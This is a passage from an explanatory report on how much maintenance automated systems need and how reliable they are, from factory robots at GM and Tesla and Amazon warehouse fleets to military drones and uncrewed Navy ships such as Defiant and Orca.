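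A comparison of two of the factories shows the value of having maintainers close by. One of the 23-robot lines stopped nearly twice an hour, more often than any other system. Well-trained maintenance workers were always present and could easily reach the machines, and the average stoppage lasted seven minutes. At another factory, a two-robot system stopped only about 0.7 times an hour, but each stoppage took 24 minutes. The first system lost 19% of its production time and the second lost 28%.

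Layout also mattered. In the arc-welding factory, failed welds caused just over half of all stoppages. Workers could not see the welding properly from outside the enclosure, so they had to stop the system and go in to find out what had happened. That system lost 31% of its time, more than any other.

Sickler gives more recent figures, which he attributes to research in the *International Journal of Performability Engineering* with data from more than 400 factories. Cells were working 88% of the time and ran for an average of 87 minutes between stops, which implies that the average stop lasted about 12 minutes. About 80% of the stops had nothing to do with the robot. Of the stops that the robot caused, a quarter involved a broken part. In another 45%, the robot could not reach the right position, often because something had knocked equipment out of place. Maintenance staff sometimes altered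 the program to compensate, which caused more stops later.

Sickler was president of Tend.ai, which sold software for monitoring robot cells, so he had an interest in showing that cells stop often and that the arm is seldom the cause. Jones sold no such product and found a similar pattern three decades earlier, though robots accounted for a larger share of the problems. The two sets of figures can't be used to measure how much cells have improved, because the tasks and counting rules differ.

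### General Motors in the 1980s

General Motors (GM) tried to automate whole factories while robots were still at this stage. Roger Smith, who became chief executive in 1981, wanted to replace expensive labour with machines and catch up with Japanese carmakers. The plan would cost an estimated $40 billion to $45 billion, with most of the capital spending going on factory automation, according to Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution*.

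The best-known example was GM's Hamtramck plant in Detroit, which opened in 1985 at a cost of $500 million with 260 robots and 50 driverless carts (University of Texas at Austin, *GM's Plants*). Susumu Uchikawa, an adviser from Toyota, had warned GM against combining untested automation with a new workforce. Lean Blog (2016) reports that carts wandered off course and that robots unable to tell two models apart fitted Buick bumpers to Cadillacs. It adds that painting robots sprayed one another, so GM had to send cars to an old Cadillac plant for repainting.

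Machine breakdowns caused only some of these problems. The guided vehicles often broke down, according to University of Texas at Austin's *Results*. The wrong bumpers came from a failure to identify the car, and the stray paint probably came from programming or sequencing faults. Computers that monitored the line produced more data than workers had time to read, which delayed adjustments to the robots. None of these accounts describes arms wearing out. Tuck School of Business likewise attributes the worst shortfall, in which some plants ran at 50% of capacity, to glitches in computer-integrated systems.

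Upkeep also undermined the financial case for automation. Robert Lutz, who held senior posts at several American carmakers, argued that GM had merely replaced direct labour with indirect labour and huge capital costs. The technicians an automated plant needed cost much more than the hourly workers they replaced. The plant also had to run at full capacity to earn back its cost, which made every stoppage more expensive.

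Unreliable machinery does not explain GM's wider decline. The company went through two major strikes in the mid-1980s, and its board kept approving the spending after internal studies had found little progress against Toyota. University of Texas at Austin's *Failure Reasons* attributes GM's main error to how it managed production. It compares GM's own plants with NUMMI, an old GM factory in California that Toyota managed as a joint venture. Toyota simplified job categories, organised workers into teams and gave them more power to stop the line when they saw a problem, rather than filling the factory with new machines.

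GM was also short of money by the time it retreated. In November 1986, The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reported a quarterly loss of $338.5 million on new cars in the domestic market and capital spending $2 billion over budget. Pressure to cut investment fell on high-tech programmes whose benefits were in doubt. The article describes GM scaling back its plans for further automation, not removing robots it already had.

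### Tesla's Model 3 line in 2018

Tesla made a similar attempt three decades later, with much better robots. It planned to build its Model 3 car with very little manual work, but production fell months behind. In April 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, conceded that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'*).

The trouble was concentrated in a few places. In its first-quarter letter to shareholders, Tesla (2018) listed parts of the battery module line, part of the system that moved materials and two steps of general assembly, where workers and machines fit components into a painted body. In its second-quarter letter, Tesla (2018) added the robotic lifters that brought components to the assembly line.

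| Equipment | What went wrong | What Tesla did |
|---|---|---|
| Robot placing fibreglass mats on batteries | Could not pick up the soft mats dependably | Removed it |
| Conveyor network | Too complex, and did not work | Removed it |
| Battery module line | Fully automatic process could not reach the planned rate | Added semi-automated lines and improved the original |
| Hundreds of robotic lifters | Relatively high downtime on a crowded line | Kept improving the line and built a simpler second one |
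| Body welding | No serious problem reported | Kept it automated |

Musk told investors that Tesla's mat-laying robot was a very complicated machine with a vision system, and that human hands are far better at picking up fluff (Fortune, 2018). The robot often missed the mat or put it in the wrong place, which stopped the line each time. No part had broken, so better motors or gearboxes would not have helped. When tests showed that the battery sounded about the same without the mat, Tesla removed the robot.

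The conveyors may have been a design problem as much as a maintenance one. In an interview reported in BloombergQuint's *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3*, Musk called them a "crazy, complex network" but gave no breakdown figures. The lifters are the clearest case of poor availability, since Tesla itself cited their downtime. They were also numerous and closely packed, like the 23 welding robots in Jones's study, but with many more machines that could hold up the line.

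Tesla continued to use automation. In the last week of June 2018 it built 5,031 Model 3s, and the new, simpler line assembled roughly 20% of them, according to Tesla (2018), so the original line with the lifters still assembled about 4,000. Stamping, body welding, painting and battery assembly remained highly automated. Quality and production cost were about the same on both assembly lines. General assembly made up only about 3% of the car's cost, excluding components, so even perfectly reliable robots there could not have saved more than that.

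Shortly before Musk's admission, Max Warburton, an analyst at Sanford C. Bernstein, had concluded that "automation in final assembly doesn't work" and that many carmakers had already tried it. The evidence from Tesla supports the narrower conclusion that robots coped well with rigid steel panels that arrived in the same position every time, but badly with soft materials and with a crowded line that needed hundreds of machines to work at once.

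### Warehouse fleets

Amazon avoided the problem of machines working in series when it automated its warehouses. In 2012 it bought Kiva Systems, whose low, wheeled robots drive under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker at the edge of the floor. The worker picks out the item, and the robot takes the shelves away. The robots navigate by coded markers on the floor, and a fence keeps people out.

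Any of these robots can carry any set of shelves. If one stops, software can give its job to another and route traffic around it until somebody removes it. Staff who enter the fenced area wear a vest that robots can detect from a distance, so the robots avoid them and work can continue on the rest of the floor. A technician can then repair the faulty robot in a workshop while a spare does its work.

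A made-up example shows how much this arrangement helps. Suppose a robot has an MTBF of 1,000 hours and each repair takes 24 hours. A warehouse owner can keep an average of 1,000 robots working by buying 1,024. If 23 equally reliable robots stood in a welding line where each failure stopped the whole line until the robot was repaired, the line would run only 64% of the time. Interchangeable robots don't protect against a fault they all share, such as a crash of the software that directs them.

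Replacing a broken robot with a working one shortens the interruption, but the broken one still takes as many hours to repair. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot and that its robots worked at more than 300 sites. It said its highly automated warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, which opened in 2024, needed 30% more people in reliability, maintenance and engineering jobs. These figures don't measure how often the robots fail or how many technicians each one needs.

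The robots' reliability depends partly on fences, floor markers and leaving the picking to people. Amazon has since introduced robots that move among workers and arms that handle individual items, which gives up some of that protection. Factories make similar adjustments. Clares' Equipment, a British manufacturer that Jones describes, at one time rejected more than 10% of the parts its robots processed. It had to correct the jigs that held the parts and make the machines supplying them far more accurate. The firm eventually ran 14 robots, and all but the first three paid for themselves within three years. A supplier of robot systems told the same trade magazine that the robot, at £30,000 to £50,000, could be as little as a quarter of the total cost, with the rest going to integration, controls, training and new machinery to work alongside it.

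## The maintainers and money behind military drone aircraft

A military drone may be hundreds of miles from its mechanics when its engine fails, and it then usually crashes, whereas a factory robot can stop safely and has maintainers in the same building. Most large drones still have pilots, who fly them by radio or satellite link from a ground station, often beside a sensor operator who works the cameras. Taking the crew out of the aircraft moved their jobs to the ground, where mechanics, armourers and refuelling teams already worked.

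Removing the pilot also weakened the case for building the aircraft well. Designers of crewed aircraft pay for backup systems and high-grade components to protect the pilot. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005) warned that both might be dropped in design reviews once there was no pilot to protect. The aircraft would then be cheaper to build but more likely to crash and more dependent on maintenance. The incentive to cut was strong, since leaving out the cockpit and its equipment could save 3,000 to 5,000 pounds of weight, or $4.5 million to $7.5 million per aircraft at the roadmap's rate of about $1,500 a pound.

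Peck reports in *Pentagon unhappy about drone aircraft reliability* that General Hal Hornburg, who led the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, rejected the idea that drones were simple expendable vehicles.

### The Pentagon's reliability study

The US Defense Department completed its first comprehensive study of drone reliability in 2003, and the roadmap updated the findings two years later. Most of the data came from three aircraft. The Pioneer was a small Israeli design that the Navy and Marines flew from ships and land. The Hunter was a larger Israeli design for the Army, and the Predator was an Air Force drone that could fly for most of a day.

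| Aircraft | MTBF (hours) | Availability | Chance of a failure-free mission | Mishaps per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer, early version | 9.1 | 74% | 80% | 363 |
| Pioneer, later version | 28.6 | 78% | 95% | 179 |
| Hunter, before 1996 | not given | not given | not given | 255 |
| Hunter, from 1996 | 21.2 | 99% | 97% | 24 |
| Predator, early version | 32.0 | 40% | 74% | 43 |
| Predator, later version | 55.1 | 93% | 89% | 17 |

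In this study, a failure is a fault that led to a cancelled or abandoned mission, and weather does not count. The intervals between failures are not much longer than the 24 hours that Carlson and colleagues recorded for ground robots in the same period. The services had not required much more, setting a mean time between failures of 10 hours for the Hunter and 25 for the Pioneer. The later Pioneer met that requirement but missed its availability target of 93%.

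The early Predator's 40% availability figure understates how reliable the aircraft was. During a deployment to Hungary in 1996 and 1997, weather and system faults together prevented 60% of 315 planned missions, and the table's 40% is presumably the share that took off. System faults alone cancelled only 12% of the planned missions.

The columns are also not fully consistent with each other. With an MTBF of 21.2 hours, a Hunter would have a 97% chance of finishing its flight only if the flight lasted less than 40 minutes, but Hunters stay up for hours. The MTBF probably includes faults that mechanics found before take-off, which would not count against a mission already under way. The roadmap described the services' reporting as inconsistent and sometimes inaccurate or incomplete, and recommended a single format with agreed definitions.

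The mishap rate is the number of serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours. At the time, an accident was Class A, the most serious category, if it caused a death, the loss of the aircraft or more than $1 million in damage. A Pioneer cost too little for its loss to qualify, so the study counted Pioneer crashes from the next category down.

Crewed military aircraft crashed much less often. Over their service lives, the F-16 fighter had 4.1 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours and the U-2 spy plane had 6.8. The two versions of the Predator together had 20, about five times the F-16's rate, and the two versions of the Pioneer had 281, nearly 70 times the F-16's rate. *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Bone and Bolkcom, 2003), a briefing for Congress, put the accident rate of drones at 100 times that of crewed aircraft. That is roughly right for the early Pioneer but far too high for the Predator.

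Lifetime rates also favour older aircraft, because they average the crashes of the first few years with decades of safe flying. In the roadmap's comparison of aircraft at the same number of accumulated flight hours, the rates for most of the drones followed much the same path as those for early crewed military aircraft. The Pioneer was the clear exception, and the Army's small Shadow drone was a lesser one.

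### What broke

The study sorted failures into five groups. Propulsion covers the engine, fuel supply, propeller and electrical generators. Flight control covers the software, navigation and actuators (the motors that move the control surfaces). The human group also includes faults in ground equipment.

| Aircraft | Propulsion | Flight control | Communications | Human and ground | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
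| Pioneer, early | 29% | 29% | 19% | 18% | 5% |
| Pioneer, later | 51% | 15% | 13% | 19% | 2% |
| Hunter, from 1996 | 38% | 5% | 31% | 7% | 19% |
| Predator, early | 23% | 39% | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Predator, later | 53% | 23% | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| Israeli fleet | 32% | 28% | 11% | 22% | 7% |

Propulsion's share of failures roughly doubled between versions of the Predator. The two tables together suggest that engine failures also became more frequent, although the roadmap cautioned that the larger share did not necessarily mean this. The earlier version's MTBF of 32 hours is about 31 failures per 1,000 flight hours, of which about seven (23%) involved propulsion. The later version had only 18, but nearly ten involved propulsion. If failures were counted the same way for both versions, propulsion failures rose by about a third while every other kind fell.

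The likely reason is the later Predator's new turbocharged engine, which its designers fitted along with a propeller with adjustable blades to make the aircraft faster. The engine accounted for nearly 70% of the propulsion failures and the propeller for another 10%. On the Pioneer, by contrast, propulsion failures fell from about 32 to 18 per 1,000 hours, although the Navy never made a planned switch to a more reliable engine.

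Flight control improved on both aircraft. On the Pioneer, digital equipment replaced an analogue system for measuring airspeed and altitude. Predator crews learned more about how the aircraft handled and stopped flying it in some conditions. The Predator's human and ground failures fell from about five per 1,000 hours to fewer than one. The roadmap credits this drop largely to simulator training and better information for pilots.

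The share of drone failures attributed to human error depends heavily on what is counted. In the Pentagon study, the average across the US drones was 17%. According to Adams (2005), other studies put the share between 34% and 51%, and an Air Force review found human factors in 133 of 221 drone accidents, or 60%. The Air Force reviewers looked for human factors anywhere in an accident, so an engine failure that a pilot then mishandled could count. The Pentagon study assigned each failure to a single group, and most of its failures were aborted missions, not crashes. A worn engine may end many missions early without causing a crash, but a bad landing can easily destroy the aircraft.

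Automation could prevent some of those landings. General Charles Krulak, then commandant of the Marine Corps, blamed the Pioneer's high accident rate on its inability to take off, land or carry out a mission automatically. But automatic landing doesn't make the engine more reliable, and the engine was the largest source of failures on the later versions of both the Pioneer and the Predator.

### Repairing the Hunter's design

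The Hunter was nearly scrapped. Three of them crashed within about three weeks in August and September 1995, and the Pentagon decided against full production. The roadmap says in one place that the crashes contributed to the decision, and in another that unreliability was the reason for it. But the Army had 62 aircraft and wanted some return on the money it had spent.

The programme office and its contractor, TRW, listed how each critical subsystem could fail and how serious each failure would be. They set up review boards with the power to order design changes. The actuators were the main cause of the crashes, and engineers raised the actuators' mean time between failures from 7,800 hours to 57,300. They also worked on the engine and the data link. The aircraft was flying again three months after the last crash.

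Over the next two years, the system's MTBF doubled from four hours to eight, and by 2005 it was over 21. The mishap rate fell from 255 per 100,000 hours to 24. Better actuators can explain much of that drop, but probably not all. Raising an actuator's MTBF from 7,800 hours to 57,300 cuts its failures from about 13 per 100,000 hours to fewer than two. If a Hunter had ten actuators and the failure of any one caused a crash, the improvement would have prevented about 110 crashes per 100,000 hours, just under half the drop.

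The roadmap estimates that a design change costs 1,000 times as much in early production as during design, and 10,000 times as much in full production. The Predator programme left much of this work until late. It grew out of a technology demonstration, and officials began writing its formal requirements only after the demonstration ended. Almost continuous deployments from March 1996 delayed operational testing, so the Air Force found many faults while flying real missions.

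### Mishap rates as flight hours grew

The Reaper, a larger successor to the Predator, was designed to correct several of these weaknesses. Its planned actuators had a mean time between failures of 2,000 hours, compared with 150 hours on earlier Predators. Designers made the flight control system triple-redundant and divided the control surfaces into two rudders, four ailerons and four elevators, so that the aircraft could lose one and keep flying. They aimed for one failure per 100,000 flight hours.

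These changes reduce mishaps more than they reduce maintenance work. If each of the ten control surfaces has one actuator with a mean time between failures of 2,000 hours, an actuator on the aircraft will fail every 200 hours on average. The Reaper can probably land safely afterwards, but a mechanic still has to replace the part.

The accident rates did fall a long way. The 2003 study gave the later Predator a rate of 31, according to Peck, and the 2005 update gave 17. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a Predator commander later put the fleet's rate at about 6.6 and said it was falling faster than the F-16's had at the same stage. He thought it unfair to call the Predator accident-prone when his small fleet was flying about ten times as many hours as a typical F-16 wing in combat. Heavy flying explains why people heard about so many crashes, but the rate already accounts for hours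 flown.

In the 2017 fiscal year the Reaper had four Class A mishaps in 292,000 flight hours, or 1.4 per 100,000, according to Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018). That rate is close to the original target and well below the F-16's lifetime rate. The roadmap listed a rate of 88 per 100,000 hours for the high-altitude Global Hawk, based on few flights. Between 2012 and 2017 the Global Hawk had one Class A mishap, although its annual flight hours almost tripled.

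Air Force Times attributes the long decline to operators' practice and growing flight hours. More flying exposes faults for engineers to correct and gives crews experience, though it does not make an engine last longer. The whole US military drone fleet took 17 years to fly its first 100,000 hours, but by 2017 the Reapers alone were flying nearly three times that many in a year.

The improvement has since levelled out. For the 2023 fiscal year, the Air Force initially reported 2.91 serious mishaps per 100,000 hours for all its uncrewed aircraft, the highest rate since 3.58 in 2016, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024). Ten aircraft of all types were destroyed that year, six of them Reapers. But a single year's rate is based on a few accidents. With four mishaps in 292,000 hours, the Reaper's underlying rate in 2017 could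 plausibly have been from 0.4 to 3.5, so the higher figure for 2023 may be due to chance.

Changes in damage thresholds complicate comparisons of accidents over long periods. The Class B threshold rose from $500,000 to $600,000 in October 2019, so some accidents that once counted as Class B no longer do.

Mishap rates count accidents and exclude aircraft that an enemy shoots down. An air force has to replace those too, but their loss reflects the danger of the airspace rather than the reliability of the aircraft. A patrol that keeps one drone in the air all year flies 8,760 hours. It would have a serious accident about every seven months at the Predator's lifetime rate in the roadmap, and every four years at the 2023 rate.

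### Staffing a patrol around the clock

A drone patrol needs far more people than the two at the controls. A post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. If each person has 32 hours a week left after leave and training, the post needs 5.25 people. Keeping both a pilot and a sensor operator on duty therefore takes 10 or 11 people.

If three analysts also watch the video at any time and each flight hour requires four hours of maintenance, the patrol needs about 16 analysts and 21 maintainers, bringing the total to 47 people. These figures are illustrative and leave out commanders, weapons crews and the extra flying needed to reach the patrol area.

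Autonomy could reduce some of these jobs much more easily than others. In 2005, the Office of the Secretary of Defense was already planning to determine when one pilot could safely control several drones. If each pilot in the example supervised four aircraft, the patrol would need about four fewer people, or 8% of its staff. If software also replaced the sensor operators and two of the three analysts on duty, the total would fall to about 28 people, three-quarters of them maintainers.

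Reducing maintenance can save more staff than reducing the number of pilots. Maintenance hours per flight hour on the Army's Chinook, a crewed transport helicopter, fell by 48% after managers adopted commercial scheduling methods, according to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2026). The average time between unscheduled repairs rose by 70%. With a similar cut, the imaginary patrol would need ten fewer maintainers, more than twice the saving from having each pilot supervise four drones.

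Even with a better schedule, the Army still lacked enough working Chinooks. Maurer (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in *Military Readiness* that the helicopter missed its availability goal every fiscal year from 2015 to 2024, and that programme officials blamed a shortage of depot maintainers. Other crewed fleets are also short of maintainers. Only two trained technicians are available for one type of work on the B-2 bomber. Drone programmes that need similar skills would have to compete for the same people.

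### The cost of keeping drones in service

The Gray Eagle, an Army drone closely related to the Predator, is the one uncrewed aircraft among the 14 US weapon systems with critical growth in operating and support costs. Its estimated costs rose by 31%, or $4.6 billion in 2024 dollars, between 2017 and the 2023 review, which implies a new estimate of about $19 billion. The increase per unit was $14 million.

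Part of this increase comes from using the Gray Eagle for longer, since the Army added six years to the period covered. Another part comes from contractors' engineering work on hardware and software, which the earlier estimate left out. The Army also reported higher costs for maintainers and for crews, which the aircraft still needs even though they are not on board. GAO does not cite worsening reliability as a cause.

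Crewed aircraft on the list had similar problems. The estimate rose by 78% from 2010 for the MH-60S, a Navy helicopter, and by 26% from 2013 for the Advanced Hawkeye, a radar plane. The periods and causes differ too much to tell whether crewed or uncrewed aircraft have the worse record.

Software updates can reduce maintenance, but installing them adds work. GAO describes a remotely operated gun mount that lets a soldier fire from inside an armoured vehicle. Operators sometimes switched it on without releasing the locks that hold it still during travel, which could damage the housing. The Army wrote a software update that warns them, released it in August 2024 and gave units 120 days to install it. By July 2025, units had reported completing the update on fewer than half of the mounts. Officials said that units may have had too few people to install it and too little money to ship the discs.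 Full installation could save up to $7.7 million a year.

In a simpler change, engineers on the same programme replaced a thermal camera that had moving parts with several fixed cameras, which leaves less to wear out. Drone designers can make similar choices if they accept the extra weight or cost.

The largest saving from autonomous combat aircraft may come from flying them less in peacetime. Crewed jets accumulate wear in peacetime because fighter pilots need regular practice. Software doesn't need that practice, so autonomous aircraft could spend most of the year in storage. This would reduce the maintenance that depends on flight hours, but seals and batteries would still age, and technicians would still have to inspect the aircraft and update their software.

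Flying less would also slow the discovery of faults. A fleet of 100 combat drones that each flew 50 hours a year would take 20 years to reach 100,000 flight hours. Simulators could train the software in the meantime, but they would not reveal that an actuator wears out early unless engineers already knew to model that wear.

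## Ships and submarines with no crew to repair them

A drone aircraft normally returns to its mechanics within a day or two, but the US Navy wants uncrewed ships to stay at sea for 30 days at a time. Crewed ships stay out longer than that only because sailors deal with faults as they arise. An uncrewed ship's machinery has to last the whole voyage or fail in ways that still let the ship carry on. Small attack boats that navies expect to lose largely avoid this problem.

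### What the crew does

A ship's engineers spend much of the day walking around the machinery, looking, listening and feeling for anything unusual. They clean the strainers that keep weed and jellyfish out of the seawater cooling pipes, change fuel and oil filters, and top up the lubricating oil. They tighten a dripping pipe joint before it starts to spray and pump out the water that collects at the bottom of the hull. When a circuit breaker trips or a sensor gives a false alarm, someone checks the equipment and resets it.

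Most of these jobs are easy, but leaving one undone can stop the ship. For instance, rough weather stirs up sediment in a fuel tank, which clogs a filter. An engineer who sees the fuel pressure falling can switch to a second, clean filter in a minute or so and then wash out the first. With nobody aboard to do this, the clogged filter cuts off the fuel and the engine stops. If the generator draws on the same fuel, the ship soon has only its batteries to run the steering and radio.

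Designers can automate the switch with a pressure sensor and a powered valve, but the sensor and the valve's motor can also fail. The extra equipment also complicates budgeting. The Navy traditionally estimates a ship's cost from its weight, but officials told GAO that this may not work for a large uncrewed ship because mechanised controls change the weight of its systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy will consolidate Medium, Large USV programs*.

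An engine's record on crewed ships is also a poor guide to how it will run without a crew, because it leaves out the stoppages that the crew prevented. Suppose an engine runs for a year without stopping, but its crew prevents a stoppage every ten days on average. Without the crew, its chance of running for 30 days without stopping would be about 5%.

The Navy has done much of its testing on ships that can carry people. During a Pacific exercise in 2023, safety staff on board disabled the Overlord test ships 13 times, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Unmanned Official Optimistic On USV Testing and Improvements To Fix Autonomy*. The interventions were not necessarily breakdowns, but on a ship with nobody aboard, software or a remote operator would have had to step in.

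### The arithmetic of 30 days

Thirty days is 720 hours. The Navy's announcements give that duration but no required probability of reaching it, so take 90% as an example, and count as a failure only a fault that disables the vessel. If the failure rate is constant, the survival formula gives:

MTBF = 720 / −ln(0.9) ≈ 6,800 hours

where ln is the natural logarithm.

The 6,800 hours apply to the whole vessel, including its engine, generator, cooling, steering, computers and radios. If it has ten equally reliable essential systems, each needs an MTBF of 68,000 hours, or nearly eight years of continuous running. Manufacturers claim similar figures for factory robot arms, but those arms stand on dry floors and get regular maintenance.

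| Time at sea | MTBF for a 90% chance, whole vessel | Each of ten essential systems |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 1,100 hours | 11,000 hours |
| 30 days | 6,800 hours | 68,000 hours |
| 90 days | 20,500 hours | 205,000 hours |
| 1 year | 83,000 hours | 830,000 hours |

Even if each ship had a 90% chance of sailing for a month without breaking down, a fleet would still have to rescue ships regularly. Out of 30 ships, three would break down each month on average, and the chance that all 30 would finish the month is about 4%.

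Some stoppages are easier to prevent than the formula implies, because they don't happen at random. Filters clog and oil degrades at a fairly predictable pace, so designers can install filters and oil tanks large enough for the voyage. Cracked fuel lines and failed circuit boards are harder to plan for.

### The 720-hour engine tests

In the 2021 defence authorisation act, Congress barred the Navy from starting formal development of a large uncrewed ship until it had run an engine system for 720 hours without human intervention or any preventive or corrective maintenance. 100 hours of preliminary testing came before the run. A Caterpillar diesel generator in Virginia was the first to pass, according to *U.S. Navy Successfully Completes Large Unmanned Surface Vessel Testing Milestone* (2023) from the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which buys and maintains the Navy's ships.

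By December 2024, each of the six competing teams had an engine system that had passed testing, according to NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024).

| Team | Engine | What the test covered |
|---|---|---|
| Bollinger | Caterpillar 3512C | Diesel generator |
| Fincantieri Marinette Marine | Caterpillar 3516 | Propulsion engine, lubricating oil and fuel systems |
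| Gibbs & Cox | Cummins QSK95 | Engine and electrical generator |
| Huntington Ingalls | MTU 20V 4000 M93L | Propulsion engine |
| L3Harris | Cummins QSK60 and QSM11 | Propulsion engine and a generator set |
| Austal USA | MTU 8V4000M24S | Engine system |

The last test, of Austal's engine, ran from 19 June to 5 September 2024. That is 78 days, but the preliminary hours and the 720-hour run together need only 34. NAVSEA does not explain the other six weeks. Engineers may have spent them installing and preparing the engine, or a stoppage may have forced them to restart the 720 hours, which had to be continuous. A pass on the second attempt would be weaker evidence that the engine is reliable.

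A pass shows that one engine system can run for 30 days, but it is weak evidence of the system's MTBF, since even an engine with an MTBF of 720 hours (30 days) would pass more than a third of the time. The tests also did not cover other equipment the ship needs, such as the steering gear, bilge pumps, radios and navigation software. The engine for Austal ran at a truck company's site in Utah, hundreds of miles from the sea, so it was not exposed to rolling waves or salty air.

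Some engines have qualified without completing a 720-hour test themselves. Rolls-Royce (2026), which owns the mtu brand, announced that its Series 4000 engines with 8, 12, 16 and 20 cylinders had been certified based on two 720-hour tests. These were presumably the tests of the 8- and 20-cylinder engines on the Navy's list, in which case the 12- and 16-cylinder versions qualified because they were similar. The smaller Series 2000 qualified through component tests and thousands of hours of field use. Two Series 2000 engines power Sea Hunter, an uncrewed test ship launched in 2016, which Rolls-Royce credits with tens of thousands of operating hours. The company doesn't say how often people serviced the engines in that time.

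In December 2025, Congress considered extending the rule beyond engines. TWZ's *Crew Optional Designs Could Be Barred By Law From Navy's Drone Ship* describes a draft of the next defence act that would require contracts for medium and large uncrewed ships to include a 720-hour demonstration of several key systems. The Navy could not accept delivery until the demonstration succeeded. Rolls-Royce cites both the 2021 and 2026 acts as sources of the no-maintenance requirement, so some version of the provision seems to have become law.

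### The costs missing from the plan

The Navy planned a large uncrewed fleet before it knew what the vessels would cost to maintain. Its December 2020 shipbuilding plan called for 143 uncrewed ships and submarines by 2045, with $4.3 billion to be spent on 21 of them in the first five years. GAO's *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (2022) found that the plan left out the cost of operating and sustaining them, as well as the software, data storage and testing facilities they would need. The Navy had budgeted $293 million for this digital infrastructure, but officials expected it to cost billions.

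The Navy replied that the designs were too immature for it to model operating and sustainment costs. GAO accepted that early figures would be uncertain, but it wanted a rough estimate to refine later because the Navy was promoting uncrewed vessels as affordable. If operation and support made up the usual 70% of lifetime cost, vessels that cost $4.3 billion to buy would cost another $10 billion to run. The share may well be lower for uncrewed vessels, but they still need operators ashore or on other ships, and the Navy had not yet worked out how many.

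GAO also pointed to the Navy's earlier "optimal manning" policy, which cut the crews of warships and relied more on automation. The automated systems did not work as intended, and maintenance costs rose sharply. The Navy eventually put more sailors back on the ships, which it could not do on a ship built without bunks or a galley.

The comparison has limits because a crewed warship also has to maintain its kitchens, toilets, drinking-water plant and cabin air conditioning, which a ship that never carries people doesn't need. Most of the remaining upkeep is of the machinery that moves, powers and steers the ship, where an unrepaired fault can end the voyage.

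### Building ships that can wait for repairs

The most direct remedy is to carry two of whatever might fail. Suppose a ship can get home on either of two engines. For a 90% chance that at least one will last 30 days, each engine needs an MTBF of about 1,900 hours, compared with 6,800 for a single engine. This assumes that the engines fail independently and that running alone does not strain the remaining engine. Water in a shared fuel tank would stop both, so the engines need separate tanks and filters. Technicians in port also have twice as many engines to maintain.

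Another approach is to give the vessel less machinery. Underwater gliders, which oceanographers send out for months at a time, have no propeller. A pump moves oil in and out of a bladder to make the glider rise or sink, and the wings convert part of that motion into forward travel. The pump runs only briefly on each dive, so it runs for few hours in total even on a long voyage. But gliders move at about half a knot, far too slow for most naval work.

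Designers can also build a ship to lose its abilities gradually. After an engine failure, it might slow down, switch off its less important sensors and head for port. Otherwise somebody has to fetch it, even if the repair might take only an hour. A tug travelling at 12 knots would take three and a half days to reach a ship 1,000 nautical miles out and, towing it at 6 knots, another seven days to bring it back.

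Technicians can do little at sea, so they have to do most of the work between voyages. A ship that spends ten days in port after every 30 at sea is available 75% of the time, so the Navy would need four ships to keep three at sea. Halving the port visit would raise availability to 86%. Quick access to the machinery therefore helps even if a ship never breaks down, because it shortens port visits.

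An optional crew would give some protection against breakdowns, but Navy officials have been moving away from the idea. Captain Matt Lewis, who managed the Navy's uncrewed maritime programmes, argued that letting people live aboard adds requirements, cost and complications, according to TWZ. The draft defence act would have required the first ships of a planned new class to have no systems for supporting a crew.

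### Defiant

The clearest trial of these ideas is the ship USX-1 Defiant. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set out to design a ship that would never have a human aboard at sea and chose a design by the contractor Serco, according to DARPA's *No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) Program to Build, Test, Demonstrate First Ship* (2022). Defiant is 180 feet long and weighs 240 tonnes without its load. Its hull is simple so that small yards that normally work on yachts and tugs can maintain it.

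DARPA intends Defiant to operate for up to a year without human intervention. The Maritime Executive's *DARPA Christens U.S. Navy's First Fully-Unmanned Oceangoing Ship* lists mechanical reliability among the biggest obstacles to voyages that long. Greg Avicola, who managed the programme, said "the new hardest problem" was keeping the systems reliable at sea with nobody aboard to maintain them.

According to DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, a running log of the trials, Defiant left Washington State in September 2025 and sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles to Port Hueneme, California, in five days, averaging about 9 knots. There it docked and undocked itself several times and came close to 20 knots. With nobody aboard to handle the lines, it also received water through a fuel hose from another ship. This matters because a ship that cannot refuel at sea has to return to port even if its engine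 is running well.

Defiant then sailed another 1,000 nautical miles and reached Long Beach at the end of September. Engineers spent the winter working to improve its reliability and robustness, and it went back to sea in February 2026. On 27 March, the date of the log's latest entry, it was undergoing acceptance trials of improved software for navigation and machinery control.

At the speed of the first passage, the two ocean voyages together would have taken less than ten days. That is a useful start for a new kind of ship, but far short of 30 days, let alone a year. DARPA has not published a failure count or said which faults prompted the winter's work, so the trials do not yet provide an MTBF.

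### Orca

Repair is harder still for an uncrewed submarine. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a submerged vessel can't send a full description of a fault to engineers on shore, and a leak may sink it before it can surface. The Navy's largest uncrewed submarine, Boeing's Orca, is about the size of a railway carriage, and the Navy wants it for laying mines.

Most of Orca's problems have come before its entry into service. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) says it is about five years late because of difficulty obtaining materials and building pressure vessels, the containers that protect equipment from the sea at depth. By June 2025 the Navy had spent about $885 million on Orca over eight years and was unsure whether it would become a regular programme, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

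The Navy received a test vehicle in December 2023 and the first prototype in September 2025. It accepted the prototype although some of its components were not ready, so that sea testing could start. It expected the remaining four prototypes by January 2027.

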